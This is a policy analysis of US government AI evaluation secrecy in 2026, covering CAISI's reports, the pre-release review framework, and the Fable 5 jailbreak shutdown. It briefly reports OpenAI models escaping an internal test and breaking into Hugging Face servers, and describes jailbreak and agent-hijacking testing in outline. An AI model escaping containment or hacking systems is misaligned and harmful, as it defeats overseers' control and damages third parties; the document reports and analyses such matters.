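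This is a sensible way to compare models tested on slightly different sets of tasks, but it can hide how much the results vary between benchmarks. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all the mathematics tests but nearly 40 points behind on the cyber test, where CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the results for the rest. CAISI also published only totals for each benchmark, and outsiders would need the results for each task to redo the calculation. The report therefore stays at level 4, even though it describes the method in detail.

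The reports included findings that favoured Chinese models as well as American ones. In 2025 CAISI found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and CAISI listed this among its key findings.

### More than 40 completed, at most seven published

On 5 May 2026, CAISI reported a count of more than 40 evaluations, which NIST described only as "completed". Some outlets then treated them all as public. For example, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits the centre with a public track record of more than forty evaluations.

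Five of the seven reports were out by that date. What share they represent depends on what CAISI was counting:

| What counts as one evaluation | Published by 5 May 2026 | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| A test under an agreement with a developer | 2 | under 5% |
| A report | 5 | about 12% |
| A model that a report was about | 7 | about 17% |

These figures are upper limits, because "more than 40" means at least 41 and possibly more. The first row fits NIST's wording best, because NIST counts "such evaluations" right after a sentence about tests under agreements with developers. CAISI needed no agreement to test the Chinese models, which are open-weight. On that reading, more than 95% of CAISI's evaluations with American companies have never appeared in a dedicated report.

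The top of the range is about one tested system in six, which was also the upper limit for UK AISI at the end of 2025. UK AISI's findings also reach the public through the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found several weaknesses credited to UK AISI in recent OpenAI and Anthropic documents and none credited to CAISI, although Anthropic had credited both institutes in 2025.

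Money probably explains some of the difference. Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting its regular budget and half of a two-year government loan. UK AISI had almost six times as much, and more than three times the staff. A small office may not have time to write a 20-page report, but publishing a list of the models it tested would take an afternoon.

### The red-teaming study of October 2024

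NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had withheld AI research before the centre received a security mandate. In October 2024, NIST helped run a red-teaming exercise at a computer-security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Over two days, teams of researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. They also tried NIST's guidance on AI risk and found parts of it hard to apply. NIST had a report on the exercise ready around the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it.

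WIRED revealed this in August 2025. Its unnamed sources said the report was one of several AI documents that NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they were right, officials withheld the documents without needing an order.

The sources gave no security reason for withholding a list of 139 attacks, though there might have been one, and NIST could have published the lessons about its guidance without the list. The caution was also selective, because NIST's own AI Safety Institute published its reports on Sonnet and o1 in the same few months. This account comes from one outlet's anonymous sources, so it is only weak evidence that political caution alone can keep a study unpublished. It still makes the security mandate a less complete explanation for what happened later.

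### From a deleted page to a halt

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

Around the same time, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes the claim to a senior Commerce Department official who spoke to the news site The Information. If it is accurate, the White House was already involved in running CAISI two months before the instruction to stop publishing.

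The first thing removed was the Commerce Department's 5 May web page announcing its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the link led to an error message, and then to CAISI's general website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion, and that it did not necessarily mean the agreements had ended. The page had contained no test results and its contents were already in the news, so hazardous detail can't have been the reason for removing it.

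On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal published Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow" (cited in Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*), which made CAISI's silence a public issue.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the administration has not released the instruction, so outsiders have to infer its scope from press accounts. Two accounts based on the same article differ on an important point. Hsiao described an instruction to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a pause while the administration implemented the executive order, which implies that publication would resume.

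Gizmodo names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The reported reason was a growing fear that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not give that reason on the record. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

A dispute over which group should do the work may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described it as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Pressure from OpenAI is an unlikely cause, because the company had called for a stronger CAISI the week before, although it could have wanted a stronger centre without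 wanting it to publish.

### Why did reports on Chinese models keep coming?

Less than six weeks after the Journal's article, CAISI published a 21-page report on a leading Chinese model, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The report is dated 8 July, and CAISI released it nine days later with a summary page, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3's cyber abilities, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed within a week.

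The instruction may never have applied to these models. The AI Action Plan required CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese systems, and both reports concern open-weight models, whose developers have no secret product for CAISI to protect. An administration that wants to sell American AI abroad also welcomes reports that show Chinese models trailing American ones. Any of these reasons would explain the exception, but none is about danger, and the GLM-5.2 report contains the kind of findings that supposedly prompted the halt.

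CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and the model refused none of them. It did refuse most openly malicious requests, so its safeguards seemed to depend more on a request's wording than on the task itself. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. However, none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried took over an agent built on the model.

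Someone planning an attack could learn from the published biology finding about GLM-5.2 which free model is likely to help. The harm is probably small because, as CAISI pointed out, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. The warning is more useful to companies choosing a model than to attackers. But if that reasoning justifies publishing the finding, officials would need to explain why it doesn't justify publishing at least a headline finding about an American model with stronger protections.

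The report also contains a good deal about American models, which CAISI used for comparison:

| Model | Building software exploits | Capture-the-flag challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested the three American models with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off, a configuration unavailable to the public. In July, the government published the cyber scores for one of them, Mythos Preview, a version of the model whose misuse officials reportedly feared in June. UK AISI had published its own scores for Mythos Preview in April, so there was little left to conceal. Whatever the instruction covered in practice, it did not stop CAISI from releasing leading American models' cyber scores in a report about a Chinese model.

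### Did CAISI drop its findings on censorship?

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), thinks CAISI has also become less open about China. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August 2026, he complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Readers can easily check this against the five reports.

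| Subject | DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cyber only |
| Safeguards against misuse | Yes | No | No | Yes | Cyber only |
| Agent hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cost of use | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| How widely people use it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
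| CCP narratives and censorship | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading CCP narratives as American models. It then enlarged its set of questions and found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. Nothing comparable has come out since, so Khanna is right that the findings disappeared.

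The June instruction can't have caused the omission of censorship, however, because CAISI's report on V4 Pro had already left it out on 1 May. That omission might have meant little by itself, since the report was narrow and also skipped safeguards and hijacking. The GLM-5.2 report is better evidence because it covers safeguards, hijacking and even the developer's revenue, but includes nothing on censorship.

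It isn't clear whether CAISI ran the censorship tests and didn't publish the results or stopped running them. Khanna's letter refers to a "refusal to publish findings", which assumes that there were findings. CAISI may also have shifted its focus towards capabilities and security, since figures on how widely people use the models disappeared at the same time. However, the AI Action Plan specifically called for work on censorship. The plan gives CAISI some discretion to publish "as appropriate", but in autumn 2026 NIST still described the centre's tasks under the plan as relevant and "as important as ever".

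This omission was probably a political or administrative choice rather than a security one. Telling people that a chatbot repeats party slogans doesn't help hackers or expose any American company's secrets.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap because the models are easy to obtain. The testing company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese and American models in several languages. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some Chinese models criticise their government quite freely. GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked in English whether China violates human rights. The Kimi figures show why an English example is not enough to judge a model, but the study suggests that results for Chinese models have become more mixed since CAISI last published on the subject. The US government, which once used the subject to warn buyers off Chinese AI, might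 now find the results less convenient. That is speculation, and Lutnick could settle it by saying whether the tests took place.

### Budd's case for publishing, and the case against

On 30 June, Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, became the first senator to send a letter about the halt. He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish again. The full text is in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

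Budd's argument is mainly about competition. American AI has benefited from a network of researchers and testing organisations, and open findings help all of them build better models and better tests. Businesses need to know which products are unsafe, and Budd cites CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws as an example. Budd also argues that the government can have both secrecy and openness, because the National Security Agency (NSA) can do its classified work while CAISI publishes the rest.

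In the letter, Budd concedes that the NSA should have a leading role, that adversaries may steal American technology and that hostile states could tamper with AI systems. Budd asks for publication only "to the extent possible", which would allow CAISI to leave things out. The main example concerns Chinese models, on which CAISI published two more reports within a month, though the timing doesn't show that the letter had any effect. Budd's argument is less useful to readers who want to know about American models, and Budd never claims that the public is entitled to know what the government found.

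No official has publicly made the opposing case as carefully, so it has to be inferred from the reported motive and the order itself. In early June the government had just decided to set up a classified process for judging cyber abilities, and the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Until that process existed, nobody had settled which findings were dangerous. CAISI might have released a result that the NSA later wanted to classify and been unable to take it back, and a short pause would have done much less harm than that.

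That is a reasonable argument for a few weeks of silence. It gets weaker with time, particularly since the White House finished its framework for testing models in August. It is also a better argument for checking reports before release than for stopping them. The July reports suggest that such checking was feasible, because someone allowed CAISI to publish results on exploits, jailbreaks and biology within days of finishing the work.

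### The centre after July

Fall left in July, after three months as director. Khanna's letter calls the departure a resignation in one place, but a question to Lutnick cites public reports that the White House had forced Fall out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the changes of director, the deleted page and the block on reports.

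In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November described an informal reporting line, which may be the same change at a different stage. The AP's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals.

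Some people quoted by the AP expected the move to help, since officials close to the president might win more attention and money for a tiny office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from outside advisers.

The AP also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI did publish reports in July, but the AP's description fits the months since then. The latest evaluation on record is of Kimi K3, last revised on 12 August. In late November the only news item on the centre's NIST home page was still the GLM-5.2 report, but this is weak evidence because the page had also omitted the later Kimi K3 report.

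If the halt had applied only to American models, the centre would probably have published more reports on Chinese ones by now. The exception for Chinese models may have ended, or the centre may have struggled to finish anything without a permanent director. Under the plan Reuters described, Cairncross, who helped give the instruction to stop, would probably help decide whether to start publishing again.

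## What is known about the US review of models before release?

Since August 2026 the US government has had a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable AI models before release, but it has not published the rules. Outsiders have had to infer how the system works from the presidential order behind it, remarks by mostly unnamed officials, and two confrontations in June, when an export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI held one back at the government's request. The system was still unfinished in June, so these episodes are better evidence of how the administration responds to a scare than of how it reviews models now.

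### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is short and mostly about defending computer networks. Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. These agencies only had to consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

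The framework applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order doesn't define. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for a definition. The public can tell only that the threshold depends on cyber abilities. A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking apparently wouldn't be covered, even though fear of biological weapons was reportedly one reason for the halt to CAISI's reports.

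Under the order, officials are to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it isn't clear who decides what is appropriate. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That most naturally means the decision about the threshold, but it could also cover the decision to share. Either way, Section 3 doesn't require anyone to make the results public.

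A developer who takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the company's secrets and restrict disclosure. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The two sides then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. The 30 days run up to the release to these partners, though people often describe them as the wait before a public launch. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

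The final clause of Section 3 states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The clause does not affect the government's powers under other laws, so a White House official overstated it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) by citing the order as a bar on any such licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

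### Classified, or only unpublished?

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified, adding that this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) separates the parts that are formally secret from the rest:

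| Material | Formal status | Who has access outside government |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of cyber ability | Classified | Not stated |
| Threshold for a "covered" model | Classified | Developers, "as appropriate" |
| Text of the framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Some companies; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft |

Calling the whole framework classified is therefore wrong. It also favors the government by making its choice to withhold the unclassified parts look like a legal duty. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for the framework's text. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the procedure, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for giving or refusing access, but not for the tests or the threshold.

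Some results for particular models are probably classified, because the process that produces them is classified, but the order allows officials to share assessments with researchers. Stating only that the government reviewed a named model, which is level 1 on the disclosure scale, would not reveal the tests or the threshold.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

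Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy also stressed a wider concern about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. At least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

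Anthropic took longer than 90 minutes to shut the models down, contrary to a popular account that Protect Democracy repeats. Ninety minutes was the deadline the government set when it called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June, an Anthropic source told Axios. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, about nine hours after the call and more than four and a half hours after the written order (Willison, 2026).

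The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

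### What the public saw of the evidence

The government published almost none of its evidence. In mid-June, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not released the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters and doesn't normally publish them. Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on 16 June.

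In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published in the Miami Herald. He did not specify which military uses the models made possible, according to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The essay also casts doubt on whether answering a user's prompt counts as an export, since the user never receives the model itself.

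The remedy didn't match the stated risk very well. Lutnick's letter was about who might obtain the models, but officials talked to the press mainly about the jailbreak, and the fix was a better filter. A filter limits what a foreign spy could do with Fable 5 but doesn't stop the spy from signing up. Officials did have some reason to worry about access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes an earlier dispute in which the White House said an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing to be threatened.

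Nearly everything the public learned about the jailbreak came from Anthropic or from people who had seen Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers used prompts to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

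Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders normally ask. Dozens of researchers and technology workers complained in an open letter, quoted by Sy and Hudgins of PBS News, that the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it".

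This is fairly strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak was, because a weak model can match a strong one on easy flaws and still do far worse on hard ones. The government may have worried that the same jailbreak would work on tasks where no other model matched Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set, which suggests the government was reasoning this way.

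Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Someone could test that by trying the same prompts on much harder targets and counting the successes. Anthropic's proposal for grading jailbreaks lists four criteria: breadth, the capability gained, the ease of turning it into an attack and the ease of discovering it. Anthropic's published comparison mostly concerns the capability gained. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government had run its own tests, which may have measured breadth, but the government has not published them.

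### Two versions of what CAISI found

CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards during the dispute, and two second-hand accounts of its opinion are public. The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

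Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that testers want closed. But the official's account makes the shutdown sound necessary, while Anthropic's makes it sound like an overreaction to a minor problem. Both sides cited CAISI, a small office that could not easily correct either of them because officials had reportedly just told it to stop publishing on leading models. Even a one-page summary from CAISI would have been better evidence than the two accounts.

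Anthropic and the administration also disagree about what happened before the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic maintains that the government explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and that nobody objected. Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the new executive order and had released a model it knew someone could jailbreak. Anthropic largely agrees with the last point, having said at launch that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. It also said that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful abilities. The government has published nothing from its part of that work.

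Congress couldn't check the evidence either. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what tests lay behind the decision, who had run them, and whether the department had held every model to the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They offered to hear the answers in a classified session, so the danger of making them public was no reason to refuse.

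The repair is nearly as hard to judge from outside. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Nobody has explained publicly why this level of protection was enough, or what level would have been too low. In his letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick said only that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, and the government has not published the list or the criteria for inclusion.

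### The limits on GPT-5.6

The public knows even less about the OpenAI case. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release.

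The next day OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. It had been showing officials the model for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the limit was around 20 partners and that the government was approving each customer, which was stricter than OpenAI had expected. The company publicly objected, saying this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

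By 8 July the restrictions were ending. A White House official then denied having given OpenAI clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

That may be legally correct, because OpenAI agreed to a request and no known order bound it. But it is hard to accept as a description of what happened, because a company in OpenAI's position would probably treat a request much like an instruction. OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had effectively shut down its main rival's best products, and in mid-June an official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

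Outsiders could debate a specific jailbreak of Fable 5, but for GPT-5.6 they knew only of a general concern, reported by DW, that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use advanced models to find software flaws. Officials have not said whether their tests found any problems with GPT-5.6, or what changed between late June and early July.

### The case for a confidential process

The administration has never set out a full public argument for confidentiality, but its officials' remarks and the order itself support a reasonable one. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most dangerous on the day it comes out, before anyone has repaired the flaws it can find. The official who spoke of models at the Mythos level said the review was meant to make sure the government's own security apparatus was "hardened enough". Early access helps with that only if attackers don't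 learn at the same time what the model found.

Publishing the tests could also do harm. A foreign government could learn which attacks US agencies worry about, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Because the framework is voluntary, it depends on companies trusting the government to keep information confidential.

These are good reasons to protect the tests, the threshold and any unrepaired flaws, but not the rest of the framework. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how a company can appeal, which office makes the decision or how long that office may take. In the Fable 5 case, the technique became public on the night of the shutdown, when Anthropic described it as asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws.

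### Replies from senators, developers and researchers

Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly replied on the day the White House announced that the framework was finished. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns but objected to "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" standards. They argued that customers who can't predict when the US government will switch off an American model will start to prepare for that risk, perhaps by using Chinese models.

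As evidence, the senators noted that the share price of a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the 12 June order. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons. Their general point about predictability is better, and it doesn't depend on China. A hospital that builds its systems around a model needs to know whether the model might suddenly become unavailable.

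The letter contains nine questions, with 30 days to answer. The senators wanted to know:

- how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and whether they treat similar models alike
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can present evidence and appeal
- what legal authority lies behind a request to modify a model, and how officials record it.

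The senators asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. This format addresses most of the case for secrecy, because officials could put the sensitive details in the annex and publish the rest. The senators also wanted Congress to write the framework into law, because an administration can change a voluntary arrangement at any time.

The developers object less to review than one might expect. Anthropic said during the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the models became available again, it promised officials earlier access, staff to work alongside their testers and computing power for government research. It may have made these promises only to end the dispute. But it also repeated its call for a transparent process and for rules that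 apply equally to all frontier developers, which would bind Anthropic too.

Smaller developers have a different complaint, which is that the big companies got to preview the draft. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that open-source developers had largely missed out on this preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right also wanted the text published. A company that helped shape the rules can plan its next release around them, while a newcomer may not know that it needs to ask about them. The White House said in August that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft, which would reduce the advantage but not remove it.

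Researchers can't tell what the government already tests. Protect Democracy cites a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. Outsiders who want to prevent a repeat don't know whether the federal review tests for such behaviour. The order mentions only cyber capabilities, and a test of whether a model can break into a server may not show whether it would do so without being asked.

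### What has come out since August

Officials planned to go through the finished framework with companies at a staff meeting on 4 August, but the public has been told much less. In September the Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages of records in response to Protect Democracy's request, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

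On 6 October, two Democratic senators asked the administration how much the industry had influenced the framework, which was still unreleased, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. As far as is publicly known, by early December the administration had not released the text, named the models it had reviewed under the framework, or published any results of those reviews.

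The best sign that reviews are taking place is indirect and comes from Britain. In September, UK AISI waited 17 days for US agencies to finish their own reviews. That would fit within the order's 30-day window, though nobody has confirmed that those reviews took place under the framework.

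## Which findings could do harm if published?

The reported reason for halting CAISI's reports was fear that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The administration has not publicly explained how a report about a model would make such an attack more likely, but some parts of a report certainly could. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined the term as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

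The words "might spread" matter for a testing institute because someone can steal or leak a record it never meant to publish. Bostrom also distinguished several kinds of hazard. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard, even without data, if people learn from it that something is possible. Drawing attention to a fact can be an attention hazard, even when the fact is already public. In an evaluation, the record of a successful attack is a data hazard, while a one-line finding that a model can carry one out is at most an idea or attention hazard.

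### The case for secrecy

An institute's evaluation records are likely to be more dangerous than most AI research, because its staff use versions of models that don't refuse requests, and specialists then grade the answers. A chatbot's advice on a dangerous task is of limited use to someone who can't tell whether it is right, but these records would show which answers experts judged correct.

Publication also can't be undone, whereas officials who withhold a harmless result can release it later. They can't easily tell in advance which results are dangerous, because a detail that looks trivial to a reviewer may be the only thing a malicious reader still needs. One such reader is enough to harm people who had no say in the decision to publish.

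Taken alone, this argument would rule out much ordinary biology and security research. Withholding information can also do harm, because people don't defend themselves against a danger they haven't heard of. Keeping a finding secret does little good unless somebody uses the time to build a defence. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a software flaw, and the software's maker needs three months to fix it. If the institute tells only the maker, there is about a 6% chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix. If the institute tells nobody for three years, that chance rises to about 52%.

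Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing helps attackers more than defenders. Their answer depends on whether attackers could use the knowledge and would have got it anyway, and on whether defenders can find a solution and spread it widely. They warned that AI researchers had borrowed their disclosure habits from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more, and that the same might not be true of AI.

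Cryptographers tend to favor publishing attacks, at least in their own field. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, which people can only know if the experts publish. But this argument supports publishing attacks only when somebody can still replace or repair the system.

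### Six routes to harm

The balance between attack and defence differs a good deal from one part of an evaluation to another.

| Route to harm | What publication adds for an attacker | How long the danger lasts | Do defenders gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in test materials | A lot, if experts wrote or checked them privately | Sometimes indefinitely | Rarely |
| Working ways round safeguards | A lot, for people who couldn't find their own | Until the developer blocks them | Mostly the developer |
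| Unpatched vulnerabilities | A lot | Until users install a fix | Yes, if the maker hears first |
| Signals about which model to misuse | Little, if anyone can try the models | Months, until better models appear | Yes |
| Clues to what a government knows | Little for criminals, perhaps a lot for a foreign state | Possibly decades | Rarely |
| Test items leaking into training data | Nothing directly | For as long as testers use the items | No, testers lose a working test |

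A marking scheme can be more dangerous to publish than the test question it accompanies, because it may amount to a set of correct instructions. The question alone usually reveals little, and if it came from a textbook, publishing it adds almost nothing to what an attacker could already read.

Attackers can immediately use a published method of bypassing safeguards, because a person with no skill can copy a prompt that took an expert hours to find. The danger usually ends when the developer changes its filters, which took Anthropic less than three weeks for Fable 5. But the same method may work on other companies' models, so one company's fix doesn't necessarily make it safe to publish. Reporting only that testers bypassed the safeguards is much less sensitive. UK AISI announced in December 2025 that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, and readers could not bypass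 any of them with that information.

Security researchers have a well-established routine for software flaws. They tell the maker privately, agree on a date and publish after the fix. But once the fix comes out, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, which puts anyone who hasn't updated in more danger than before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. An institute that waits for a fix before publishing should therefore probably wait until most users have installed it.

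The weakest reason to withhold a finding is that it could reveal which model is worth misusing, since developers advertise their models' abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers at first, so it evidently thought controlling access mattered more than hiding the finding. Security agencies also publicise general findings of this kind. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, NCSC warns all organisations that progress in frontier models has changed the risks they face.

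Such warnings help defenders decide how quickly to act. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the companies also said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. A hospital deciding whether to replace an old system this year or in five years needs to know how capable the models are but doesn't need to see the attacks.

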